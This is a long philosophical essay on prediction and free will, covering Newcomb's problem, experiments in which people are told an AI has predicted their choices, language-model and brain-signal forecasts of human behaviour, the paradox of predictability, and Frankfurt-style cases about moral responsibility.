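In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which only 5 percent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 percent do. The predictor expects one box from everyone in the smaller group and from about 14 percent of the larger group, chosen at random. It correctly predicts about 77 percent of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers. Guessing "both" for everyone would be right more often, 85 percent of the time, so the predictor isn't accurate by the definition used earlier. But that guess would be wrong about every one-boxer, and Newcomb's problem requires only that the forecasts vary with people's choices.

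The two theories also disagree only if the player is ignorant of something, such as which group of players she belongs to. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and the predictor asked her only whether she was one. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before she chooses that the second box is empty. She then learns nothing new from her choice, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

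Neal thinks that players facing this kind of predictor should take both boxes, and he argues for it with a simpler, "impersonal" version. The predictor finds out what most people in Toronto would do. If most would take one box, every player's second box contains the million, and if most would take both, every second box is empty. A player who thinks she is a typical Torontonian will still see her own choice as a sign of what the majority would do, so under evidential decision theory she should still take one box. But the objection that two-boxers end up poorer no longer applies. Either every player gets the million or none does, and in both cases two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

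When the predictor makes separate forecasts for different groups, the player's choice and the contents of her box are still connected only through common causes, such as her schooling, religion or genes. Neal argues that if she knew exactly what those causes were, she should clearly take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the causes are, she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

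Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, rejects the last step. The player's choice is evidence about the box only until she learns the causes, so he sees nothing wrong with one choice being rational before and the other after. Neal answers that if she would take both boxes whatever she found out, she has no reason to wait until she finds out. This is persuasive mainly to people who already think that only an act's effects should count, so Ahmed can say that Neal is assuming what he needs to prove.

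The philosopher John Pollock suggested that if some property of the players fully determines their choices, and the predictor uses it to forecast those choices, then the players only seem to choose voluntarily. Neal points out in reply that their choices would then be involuntary whether or not a predictor used the property. For the same reason, determinism could not be what distinguishes the four versions of Mara's choice.

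### Predictors that simulate the player

Statistics about groups can predict a player's choice with only limited accuracy, because her choice might depend on whether she recalls a particular memory or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal argues that a predictor that was right 9,999 times in 10,000 would have to scan her brain and run a detailed simulation of her thoughts in a simulated room. This is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Neal doubts that even a very good simulation would always make the same choice as the player, but he supposes for the sake of argument that it nearly always would.

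He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulated player is conscious, and her experience is just like the real player's. So someone facing the two boxes can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one.

In this case, causal decision theory also recommends taking one box. If she is the real player, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. With an even chance of being either, she gains ($1,000,000 − $1,000) / 2, or $499,500, on average by taking one box.

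This calculation assumes the simulated player cares what happens to the real one. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if she didn't, since they have almost identical thoughts and she may be the real one herself. If she doesn't care, the two theories disagree as before. Someone who thinks a simulation wouldn't be conscious can be sure she is the real player, and Neal would then treat the simulation like any other statistical method.

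If Neal is right, the predictor foresaw only the real player's choice, and it did so by watching someone else, the simulated player, make a similar one. Nobody foresaw the simulated player's choice. The predictor learned it only by letting her think and then looking at the result.

Neal argues against treating the two players as one person who chooses once and appears twice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority, and all the players choose at random, with the same probability of taking one box. The best probability is about 99.98 percent, because now and then the real player will take both boxes after most of the simulations have taken one. The average gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it exists only because the real player can do something the simulations did not.

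The simulation doesn't seem to make the real player any less responsible. She still goes through the reasons herself and acts on her conclusion, even though someone very like her reached the same conclusion an hour earlier. The simulated player is worse off, because the predictor created her, controls everything around her, and will presumably switch her off when she has answered. Nobody foresaw her choice, but the predictor has far more power over her than over the player whose choice it did foresee.

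### What people do when told that an AI has predicted them

Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four online studies, with 1,305 participants in all, to test how people behave in a small version of Newcomb's problem with real money. They have since changed the title of their paper from *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* to *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and that Box B contained $3 only if it had predicted that they would take Box B alone. Others read that a random device had determined what was in Box B.

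No AI predicted anyone's choice. In the first study, the program gave the same "prediction" for everyone, that they would take one box, so people in the AI group who left Box A behind gave up a dollar and gained nothing by doing so.

| Study | Participants | What they were told | Share who took one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI prediction | 41.0% |
| | | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 2 | 601 | AI prediction, no chat | 45.0% |
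| | | AI prediction after a chat with the AI | 42.0% |
| | | Random device, with or without trial draws | 15.3% |
| 3 | 303 | AI prediction, imagined cases | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert's prediction, imagined cases | 36.6% |
| | | No prediction, imagined cases | 10.6% |

Across the first two studies, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number who take one box divided by the number who take both, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people took one box. The effect differed between the studies, with the odds roughly doubling in the first and more than quadrupling in the second. The loss averaged about 43 cents per person, which is 10.7 percent of the $4 that a two-boxer gets when Box B is full and 42.9 percent of the $1 she gets when it is empty.

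In the second study, a chat designed to impress participants made no clear difference compared with the words "AI system" alone. Over eight exchanges, a chatbot asked them about an expensive purchase and their attitude to risk, summed up their personality and implied that it now knew what they would do.

In one scenario from the third study, participants imagined that a company had interviewed them and had already made its final decision, based on an AI's prediction of whether they would also interview elsewhere. Some turned down an interview with an equally attractive company, although doing so could no longer affect the first company's decision. A prediction by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than one by an AI, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

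In their second study, Naito and Shirado found no association between people's choice of boxes and their beliefs about free will and determinism, although determinists might be expected to be readier to treat their choice as already known. People who knew more about AI and people who liked taking risks were more likely to take one box. These analyses were exploratory and could have missed a weak link with free will beliefs, but they don't support the idea that one-boxers have stopped believing in their own freedom.

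The choices also don't fit a simple calculation of expected winnings. With prizes of $3 and $1, taking one box has the higher evidential expected value only if the prediction's accuracy is above (3 + 1) / (2 × 3), or two thirds. Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy after choosing but before seeing the result. Their estimates averaged 62.1 percent without the chat and 62.9 percent with it. At 62 percent, one box is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. Someone with the average belief should therefore take both boxes on either theory, but more than 40 percent of participants took one.

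Some participants put the accuracy above two thirds, which an average can hide. But if the calculation explained participants' choices, one-boxers should have given clearly higher estimates than two-boxers, and the difference was not statistically significant in either group.

Naito and Shirado suggest that people come to see the prediction and their own action as tied together, because both reflect what they are "going to do" anyway. The researchers call this predictive binding. A model that mixed evidential and causal reasoning fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential one. But the researchers inferred the strength of this binding from the choices and didn't measure it separately, so the explanation is still tentative.

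Some participants were probably confused. One wrote that the AI would have noticed their caution and expected them to choose the safe option, so they took only Box B instead. If they were right about the AI, Box B was empty and they won nothing. Confusion about the payoffs can't easily explain the whole difference between the groups, because participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing and such confusion should have affected the random groups too. But only the AI groups had much reason to make the mistake of trying to outwit a predictor.

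In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results after each. For about half of them, the AI always predicted both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share of this group who took both rose from 48.5 to 69.3 percent, so the AI seemed to become more accurate, though its prediction never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as self-fulfilling. A simpler explanation for much of the rise is that people who keep finding Box B empty learn to take the dollar. More surprisingly, about 31 percent still took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in the random groups of the second study.

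For the other half, the AI always predicted that they would take one box, so Box B was always full. Taking both would have paid $4 every time, but the share who took one box hardly changed over the five rounds. A one-boxer who found $3 in Box B could see that she had missed out on a dollar, but perhaps she took the $3 as proof that the AI understood her and didn't want to spoil that understanding.

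These people could all have taken both boxes, and the AI's supposed forecast did nothing to stop them. Their choices changed because they were told about it. In the foreseen version, the forecast about Mara stays in a computer's memory, so it can't affect her in this way. If the assistant had told her it already knew she would agree, that might have changed her answer, even if no forecast had been made.

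## Machines and brain scans that forecast a person's choices

Naito and Shirado told people about an AI prediction that no AI had made. Real systems can forecast what particular people will say or do, some using what those people have said about themselves and others using their brain activity. None is nearly as accurate as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and some well-known results look less impressive when compared with the predictions of a very simple rule.

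### Why accuracy needs a baseline

Suppose 970 of 1,000 customers agree to the assistant's request and 30 refuse. A program that always predicts agreement would be right 97 percent of the time without using any information about individual customers.

A second program uses each customer's records. It correctly forecasts 20 of the 30 refusals, but also wrongly forecasts a refusal from 10 people who agree. That makes it right about 960 + 20 = 980 customers, or 98 percent. This is one percentage point better than the simple rule, and it cuts the number of mistakes by a third, from 30 to 20.

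A third program correctly predicts 25 of the refusals but wrongly predicts that 45 other people will refuse. It is right about 925 + 25 = 950 customers, which is worse than always forecasting a yes. By the definition used earlier it isn't accurate, and neither was Neal's statistical predictor in Newcomb's problem. But its forecasts do provide some information about individuals. Of the 70 people it predicts will refuse, 25 do so, or 36 percent, compared with 3 percent of all customers. A company that wanted to avoid refusals could use it, much as a web browser can use forecasts of how people will answer permission requests.

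### Language models that imitate particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then had a language model predict each person's answers to survey questions. They first called their paper *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The November 2026 version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares it with much simpler methods.

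The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and confidence in institutions. The researchers never gave the model a person's answer to the question it had to predict. Participants answered the questions again two weeks later, which let the researchers measure how consistent their answers were.

| Method | Share of answers correct |
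|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

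Demographic details such as age, race and politics barely improved the predictions. In a further check on 200 participants, simulations given these details matched the real person's answers 61 percent of the time, but matched a simulation given no information about the person 75 percent of the time, so their answers were mostly those of a generic American. Simulations given the person's interview and survey answers matched the real person 73 percent of the time and the no-information simulation 64 percent of the time.

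Given both the interview and survey answers, the model scored 13.5 points higher than guessing the most common answer would. People's own consistency was 20.2 points above that baseline, so the model covered about two thirds of the distance. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, if someone mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

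Choices with money at stake were much harder to forecast. Participants played five economic games, in which they made decisions such as how much to share with someone else. Park and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the actual choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasting the average choice for everyone gave a typical error of 0.28, and the model with the interview and survey answers did no better, at 0.29. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The model overestimated how much people would maximise their earnings. The smaller, specially trained model had an error of 0.24, but it made the same forecast for nearly everyone. Mara's decision about her savings is arguably more like these games than like a survey question.

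Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a "digital twin". A widely used test of these twins draws on Twin-2K-500, a set of survey answers from 2,058 Americans that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. In this test, a model uses a person's answers to 500 questions to predict their answers to 88 others (*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, 2026). According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins were right 71.7 percent of the time and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested.

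That accuracy is about 87.7 percent of people's own consistency when they answered the same questions again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains this scale, on which 100 percent means that the twin matches a person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later. The scale is reasonable because people are not perfectly consistent, but it can make a forecast sound more personal than it is. In the study by Park and colleagues, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 percent (59.3 / 79.5).

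Forecasts of personality have the same problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. Average errors were often low, but many models predicted nearly the same scores for everyone. This can produce a low average error because most people score fairly near the average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

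### Choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that forecasts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and try to win as many points as possible. The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each forecast, they gave Centaur the same person's earlier choices in the experiment and the outcomes of those choices.

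The error for each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. The error is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as *p* gets smaller. Assigning a 50 percent chance to each of two options gives an error of 0.69.

| Model | Average error | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
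| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The last column converts the average error back into a probability, so the 64 percent is not the share of choices Centaur predicted correctly. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. That is a real advance in psychology, but Centaur still leaves a lot of uncertainty about a person's next choice, even with a record of what they have just been doing.

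Centaur also has trouble with some unfamiliar tasks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, and a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did. When the critics had Centaur act as a participant in a task where the better option changes halfway through, it sometimes failed to adapt at all.

Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data for *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. A model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size predicted new participants in familiar experiments as well as Centaur did, and making the models bigger hardly helped, as if they had reached a ceiling. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. In eighteen unfamiliar experiments, larger models clearly did better, with no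 sign of a ceiling.

Other critics suspected that models like Centaur mostly continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices, without using the problem the person faces. To test this, Oh and Gobet hid from the models what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but left in their earlier choices. The models lost about three quarters of the benefit of their training and predicted choices worse than chance. So they do seem to use the information that participants were responding to.

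### Forecasts from brain signals

In 2008, Soon and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a left or right button whenever they liked, and to report when they had decided which one to press. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, the researchers trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that came before each kind of press. The program could then forecast which button a person would press, using brain activity from several seconds before the person reported deciding. The forecasts were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

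Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, and again found the earliest information about the choice in a region at the very front of the brain. *Free will debates* points out that this early activity can be interpreted in more than one way. It might be a slight leaning towards one button rather than a decision. If people follow that leaning somewhat more often than not, that would fit a forecast that is wrong four times in ten.

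The readiness potential is a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that usually comes before a voluntary movement. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet made it famous in the 1980s by reporting that it begins before people are aware of deciding to move. If it started a process that the person couldn't stop, the conscious decision would come too late to affect the movement.

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a computer that monitored people's brain activity while they made movements at times of their own choosing, and gave them a signal to stop. In *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, the research group reports that people could cancel a movement even after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the signal came at least about 200 milliseconds before the movement. If it came later, they couldn't help moving. The exact point of no return probably varies from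 one movement to the next. So a forecast made as soon as the readiness potential appeared could still be wrong, and a sign that can be wrong is also a problem for Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black.

People in this experiment stopped because a computer signaled them to, so it doesn't show that they could have changed their minds unprompted. It also doesn't show that stopping has no earlier causes. In *There Is No Free Won't*, people chose between responding quickly and holding back, and their choice depended partly on how prepared the brain's movement areas already were. These results don't support the idea that people can veto an action independently of earlier brain activity.

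Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that it partly reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, which tend to be high when people happen to move. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants saw the size of their readiness potential after each movement and tried to make it smaller, but there was no evidence that they could. The signal may be a part of voluntary movement that people can't control, like the tightening of particular muscle fibres. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* mentions experiments in which the signal appeared before arbitrary choices but not before more deliberate ones. If that holds up, we can learn little from the readiness potential about Mara, who thinks about her savings for an evening.

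### Telling people what they will do

Now suppose the assistant has to show Mara its forecast before she answers, and she has decided to do the opposite of whatever it shows. The forecast will be wrong whether it shows a yes or a no.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009) analyse this problem in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. Let *P* be the forecast and *A* the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecast is correct only if *P* = *A*. But Mara answers the opposite of the forecast, so *A* = 1 − *P*. The forecaster therefore needs a *P* for which *P* = 1 − *P*, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that equation. More data and faster computers don't help, because the forecaster isn't missing any information.

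The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. In his argument, the chooser has the same information as the forecaster and is just as good at calculating, so she works out the forecast without being told it and then defies it.

Rummens and Cuypers reply that the difficulty isn't specific to human beings. Ismael (2019) gives a simple example in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. The box could be completely deterministic, and anyone who didn't have to tell it the prediction could easily predict it. Similarly, if the assistant gives up and always shows a defiant Mara the prediction "no", a friend who knows this can write down "yes", keep it hidden from Mara and be right.

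A secret forecast therefore avoids the problem, and the forecast in the foreseen version is secret. Scriven's chooser could defy even a secret forecast, but only because she could reproduce it, which Mara cannot do.

Determinism still doesn't guarantee that a perfect secret forecaster could exist. Ismael argues that the laws of nature fix what Mara will do only given the total state of the world, including the fact that there is nothing else in it. A forecaster inside the world could collect facts forever without learning that it had them all. Since nothing travels faster than light, there are also always influences that could reach Mara before she answers but could not yet have reached the forecaster. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could be infallible, but not that it could be very accurate, since influences such as distant starlight hardly matter to a decision about savings.

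Rummens and Cuypers don't think being unpredictable makes people free, since the box is unpredictable in the same way, and they don't think freedom requires it. If someone forecasts that a man will help his neighbour repair a shed, and he sees no good reason not to, he can help just as freely. But they suggest people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over forecasts they know about, even if determinism is true. Mara might go along with a forecast that fits her own reasons, but defy it if she learned the company was using it to manipulate her.

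Syrakos, in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects to using the paradox to defend compatibilism, on the grounds that it shows only that nobody can make a correct prediction while helping to make it false. That seems to have little to do with free will. The objection is fair as far as defiance goes. Mara differs from the box because she could have a reason for defying the forecast, and her having one doesn't depend on the paradox.

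### Announced forecasts that stay correct

Mara can make a yes-or-no forecast wrong by defying it, but a forecast of a number may still be correct after it is made public. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, if the forecaster allows for their reaction.

Suppose 90 percent of the assistant's customers would agree if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that some of them dislike doing what others expect, so that when the company announces that a share *p* will agree, the share who do is 0.9 − 0.5*p*. If the company announces 90 percent, only 45 percent agree. But if it announces 60 percent, the share who agree is 0.9 − 0.3, or 60 percent, so the forecast is correct.

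The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. On a graph with the announced share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, a correct forecast is a point on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve showing people's reaction can't start below the diagonal, because the resulting share can't be less than zero, and it can't end above it, because the share can't be more than 100 percent. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Ismael notes that published election forecasts affect who turns out to vote. To find the point where the curve meets the diagonal, a pollster would need to know how strong that effect is.

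The same reasoning can apply to one person if the forecast is a probability. Suppose the assistant tells Mara how likely she is to agree. If her chance of agreeing changes only gradually with the number she hears, at least one number will match her chance after she hears it. But if she refuses at 50 percent or more and agrees at anything lower, her chance of agreeing jumps from 100 percent to zero and no number is correct. If she instead tosses a coin on hearing exactly 50 percent, that forecast is correct, and one half is also the solution to *P* = 1 − *P*. A correct probability doesn't specify which answer she will give, so she can't make it false simply by saying no.

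### What success rates show about freedom

The best model in the study by Park and colleagues got about a quarter of the survey answers wrong. Those answers may have been partly a matter of chance, or earlier causes may have fixed every one of them, including causes missing from the model's data, such as a bad night's sleep or a misread question. The success rate would be the same in both cases. The apparent ceiling that Oh and Gobet found doesn't support the libertarian view either, because it could come from causes that the experiments never recorded.

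Better forecasts wouldn't prove that choices are determined, since a choice can be easy to forecast even when nothing determines it. The forecasts described here rely only on the fact that people with a certain history or pattern of brain activity choose one way more often than another.

Whether a predictable choice is less free also depends on what makes it predictable. The survey forecasts improved most when the model was given people's own accounts of their lives and opinions, which people also tend to mention when they explain their answers. If a program forecasts Mara's yes because she has often complained about managing her savings, the forecast is based on one of her reasons for agreeing. Having mentioned that reason doesn't seem to make her less free.

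## Jones and Black: an intervener who never has to act

A forecast can matter to someone who never hears of it, because another person may be waiting to act on it. In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black waits to act on a prediction of what Jones will choose. Frankfurt used the example in 1969 to attack the principle of alternative possibilities, which almost nobody doubted at the time. According to this principle, people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise.

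### From threats to Black

Frankfurt thought the principle gets some of its appeal from cases of coercion. People who give in to a terrible threat seem to have no alternative, and we don't blame them, so we naturally think we excuse them because they had no alternative. Frankfurt tested this idea with three imagined men. Each decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it.

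The first man is so stubborn that he ignores the threat, so it doesn't excuse him. The second panics, forgets his own decision and acts purely out of fear, so the threat excuses him. The third would have given in to the threat if necessary, but he acts only on the decision he had already made, so Frankfurt thought him fully responsible.

Someone might object that the third man could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt answers with the case of Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather keep his own involvement hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and does nothing unless he can tell that Jones is going to decide on something else. In that case, Black would make sure that Jones decided to do what Black wanted, and did it. Frankfurt lets the reader choose the method, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation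 of Jones's brain, as long as it would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. As it happens, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never acts.

Frankfurt concluded that Jones could not have done otherwise but is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's presence does not help explain what Jones did, so Jones can hardly offer it as an excuse. Frankfurt proposed a weaker principle instead, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

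### Why Black needs a forecast

Part of Frankfurt's conclusion, that people can be blamed for actions they could not have avoided, is easy to accept. Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, imagines that someone stood ready to force John Wilkes Booth to shoot Abraham Lincoln if Booth changed his mind. Booth could not have avoided shooting Lincoln, but we would still blame him, because he could have chosen not to. To refute the principle, Frankfurt needs a case in which Jones could not even have *chosen* otherwise.

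Whether Black's presence achieves that depends on what would make him act. If he waits for Jones to begin making the wrong choice and then stops him, Jones is free to begin. Vihvelin calls this kind of intervener "conditional". To prevent Jones from even beginning, Black has to act earlier, so he needs to know what Jones will choose before Jones chooses it. Vihvelin calls this kind "counterfactual".

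Frankfurt says little about how Black knows what Jones will decide, except that Black is "an excellent judge of such things". In a footnote, he suggests that Jones's face may always have twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. Later philosophers often used a blush instead. Hunt and Shabo (2013), in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing*, explain that Black needs a sign of this kind because his judgement, however good, has to rest on some difference between a Jones who will decide as Black wants and a Jones who won't.

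### The prior-sign dilemma

Robert Kane published an objection to such examples in 1985, and David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed it in the 1990s. Suppose Jones blushes at noon. Black takes the blush as a sign that Jones will decide a minute later to kill Smith, which is what Black wants, so he does nothing. The objection is a dilemma:

1. Either the blush, or the brain state behind it, guarantees Jones's decision, or it doesn't.
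2. If it does, something sufficient for the decision was in place before Jones made it. An incompatibilist will then deny that he is responsible.
3. If it doesn't, Jones could have blushed and then decided to spare Smith. Black would have seen the blush and done nothing.
4. Either way, Frankfurt has not given incompatibilists a case in which someone is responsible without having alternatives.

Frankfurt points out in a footnote that earlier events need not have determined the twitch. That doesn't help much, because Jones has no control over his twitch or his blush. If his decision inevitably follows from either, an incompatibilist will still object.

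Compatibilists can accept that the blush guarantees the decision. But the example was interesting because it seemed likely to persuade people who weren't already compatibilists.

Incompatibilists who believe that determinism removes responsibility only *because* it removes alternatives are relying on the principle that Frankfurt attacks, so they can't fairly use their incompatibilism to defend it. This reply doesn't work against incompatibilists who think determinism threatens responsibility because it puts the ultimate source of an act outside the person.

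### The flicker of freedom

Even if the sign is perfectly reliable, Jones seems to have one alternative, since he could show a different sign. If he had not blushed, Black would have stepped in, and Jones would not have decided on his own to kill Smith. Defenders of the principle say that this small difference, which philosophers call a "flicker of freedom", explains why Jones is responsible.

John Martin Fischer replies that the alternative has to be "robust", meaning substantial enough to help explain why Jones deserves blame. In Fischer (2012), *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, a robust alternative must at least involve voluntary behaviour. Blushing is not voluntary, so the fact that Jones might not have blushed is a poor explanation of why he deserves blame.

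Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, notes that the victim dies whether or not the intervener acts, but the agent commits murder only if the intervener does not act. The defender can therefore describe the alternative as not being a murderer, which is a very large moral difference even if a slight sign would have been enough to bring it about.

This reply is better but incomplete. Jones knows nothing about Black, and if only an involuntary blush separates the two outcomes, he does not choose between them. He could have turned out not to be a murderer in roughly the way that someone could have turned out not to be tall, without choosing it. Defenders of the principle therefore have a stronger case when Jones could have *done* something different before Black stepped in.

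### Fischer's deterministic example

Most attempts to escape the dilemma avoid determinism, but Fischer also defends a version that assumes it. Black wants Jones to vote for Barack Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip doesn't intervene, Jones will choose Obama a moment after raising his left eyebrow, or the Republican a moment after raising his right. Jones raises his left eyebrow. Because Black knows that determinism is true, he knows he won't need to intervene. If Jones had raised his right eyebrow, the chip would have made him choose Obama.

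Fischer claims that determinism and Black together leave Jones unable to choose the Republican, and that Black's readiness to act makes no difference to Jones's responsibility. So if Jones isn't responsible, a lack of alternatives is not the reason. Fischer doesn't ask incompatibilists to agree that Jones is responsible, and he leaves open whether determinism alone takes away alternatives. He argues separately that determinism doesn't threaten responsibility in any other way.

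Widerker and Goetz (2012), in *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense*, ask what prevents Jones from choosing the Republican once he has raised his left eyebrow. Black doesn't, because he has relaxed. The laws of nature ensure that Jones *will* choose Obama, but Fischer has left open whether that means Jones *must*. Black's certainty about what Jones will do doesn't stop Jones from doing something else. This seems right, and it means Fischer's example needs the assumption about determinism that he wanted to avoid.

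They also object to the step from "Black is irrelevant" to "the lack of alternatives is irrelevant". If a neighbour knows that a man has an elderly mother, it follows that he has one. The neighbour's knowledge is irrelevant to whether the man ought to look after her, but the fact that he has an elderly mother is relevant.

The philosopher David Palmer accepts, for the sake of argument, that Black and determinism together remove Jones's alternatives, but he asks why their removal should be irrelevant to Jones's responsibility. Fischer's reason seems to be the same as Frankfurt's, that Black had no effect on what Jones did. But facts that have no effect on a decision can still matter to whether someone deserves blame. Suppose Jones has an irresistible desire to break a promise, tries as hard as he can to resist it, and fails. His effort doesn't explain his decision, since he would have broken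 the promise whether or not he had tried, but it is a good reason not to blame him.

Palmer's case shows that Frankfurt's reason is incomplete, but it doesn't show that Black matters, because the effort shows that Jones cared about his promise, while an idle chip reveals nothing about him. Fischer could say that a fact affects Jones's blame only if it explains what he did or reveals something about his attitude. Palmer would answer that this rule has counterexamples too. For example, a man might stay at home because he doesn't feel like working, and also happen to be ill. His illness seems to excuse him, although it doesn't explain why he stayed at home or reveal anything about his motives. Philosophers disagree about whether it does excuse him.

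### Mele and Robb's two processes

In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, Mele and Robb (1998) try to avoid Kane's and Widerker's objections with an example that doesn't rely on a sign. In their story, Bob is thinking about stealing a car. Without Bob noticing, Black starts a second process in Bob's brain that will make him decide to steal it at a particular moment, unless his own thinking produces that decision at the same moment. Bob's own thinking is not deterministic, and it does produce the decision then. Black starts his process whatever signs Bob shows, so he doesn't need a forecast.

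As Ginet and Palmer (2010) describe the case in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, the second process would cause the decision at the exact moment Bob actually makes it. He therefore has no time to decide differently before the process takes effect.

Critics ask what stops Black's process at that moment. If it is still running, it should cause Bob's decision, which would then have a deterministic cause. Mele and Robb reply that Bob's brain is built so that his own thinking causes the decision when the two processes coincide. Some critics doubt that this stipulation is coherent.

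A second problem concerns what would happen if Bob's thinking were heading towards leaving the car alone. Mele and Robb add that Black's process disables the brain connections he would need for that decision. But if his thinking can now lead to only one result, it is not obvious that it remains undetermined. Derk Pereboom compares it to an atom that can swerve at random but is falling through a tube that fits it exactly. The tube doesn't push the atom downwards, but the atom can't go anywhere else. Pereboom thinks it unclear whether the atom's path is still undetermined. (The disabled connections also raise doubts about whether Bob can respond to reasons, which is a different requirement for responsibility.)

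In a later variant, both processes cause Bob's decision, much as two gunmen might each fire a fatal shot. We then no longer have to explain which process caused it. But the variant lacks the feature that made Frankfurt's example so striking, which is that whatever took away Jones's alternatives did nothing to produce his decision.

### Cases with a necessary first step

Pereboom and David Hunt independently devised cases in which the sign Black watches for doesn't guarantee the decision. In Pereboom's example, Joe is thinking about cheating on his taxes. He can't decide to pay in full unless he first gives a certain amount of attention to the moral reasons for doing so. Even then, he might decide to cheat. If he reached that level of attention, Black would make him decide to cheat. He never reaches it, and he decides to cheat on his own.

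In Hunt's example, Smith insults Jones, and Jones finds the idea of killing Smith more and more appealing until he decides to do it. To decide against it, he would first have had to consider not killing Smith. He never does, but if he had, Black would have intervened. Hunt and Shabo call such cases "buffered" because the person would have to pass through an intermediate state before deciding otherwise.

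These cases are meant to avoid both parts of the dilemma. Nothing determines that Joe will cheat, since he could have given morality more attention. But he can't decide to pay without first doing that, and if he does it, Black prevents him from deciding to pay.

Palmer and Christopher Franklin object that Joe still had an alternative at the moment he decided. He could have started thinking about morality instead. Black would then have intervened, but this would have taken time, so Joe would have decided to cheat slightly later. They say he is responsible only for deciding to cheat *at that moment*, which he could have avoided.

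Hunt and Shabo reply with the example of Zeke, who stares at his victim for one second before deciding to shoot. If he had stared for two seconds, he would be to blame for the same thing, deciding to shoot, and the extra second would hardly matter. They contrast Joe with Patsy, who has a Martian chip in her brain that will make her decide to set off a bomb. She can wear a lead-lined helmet to delay the decision for several minutes, until the crowd has gone. She may be responsible for *when* she decides, but not for the decision itself. Joe clearly seems responsible for more than the timing, so this reply succeeds.

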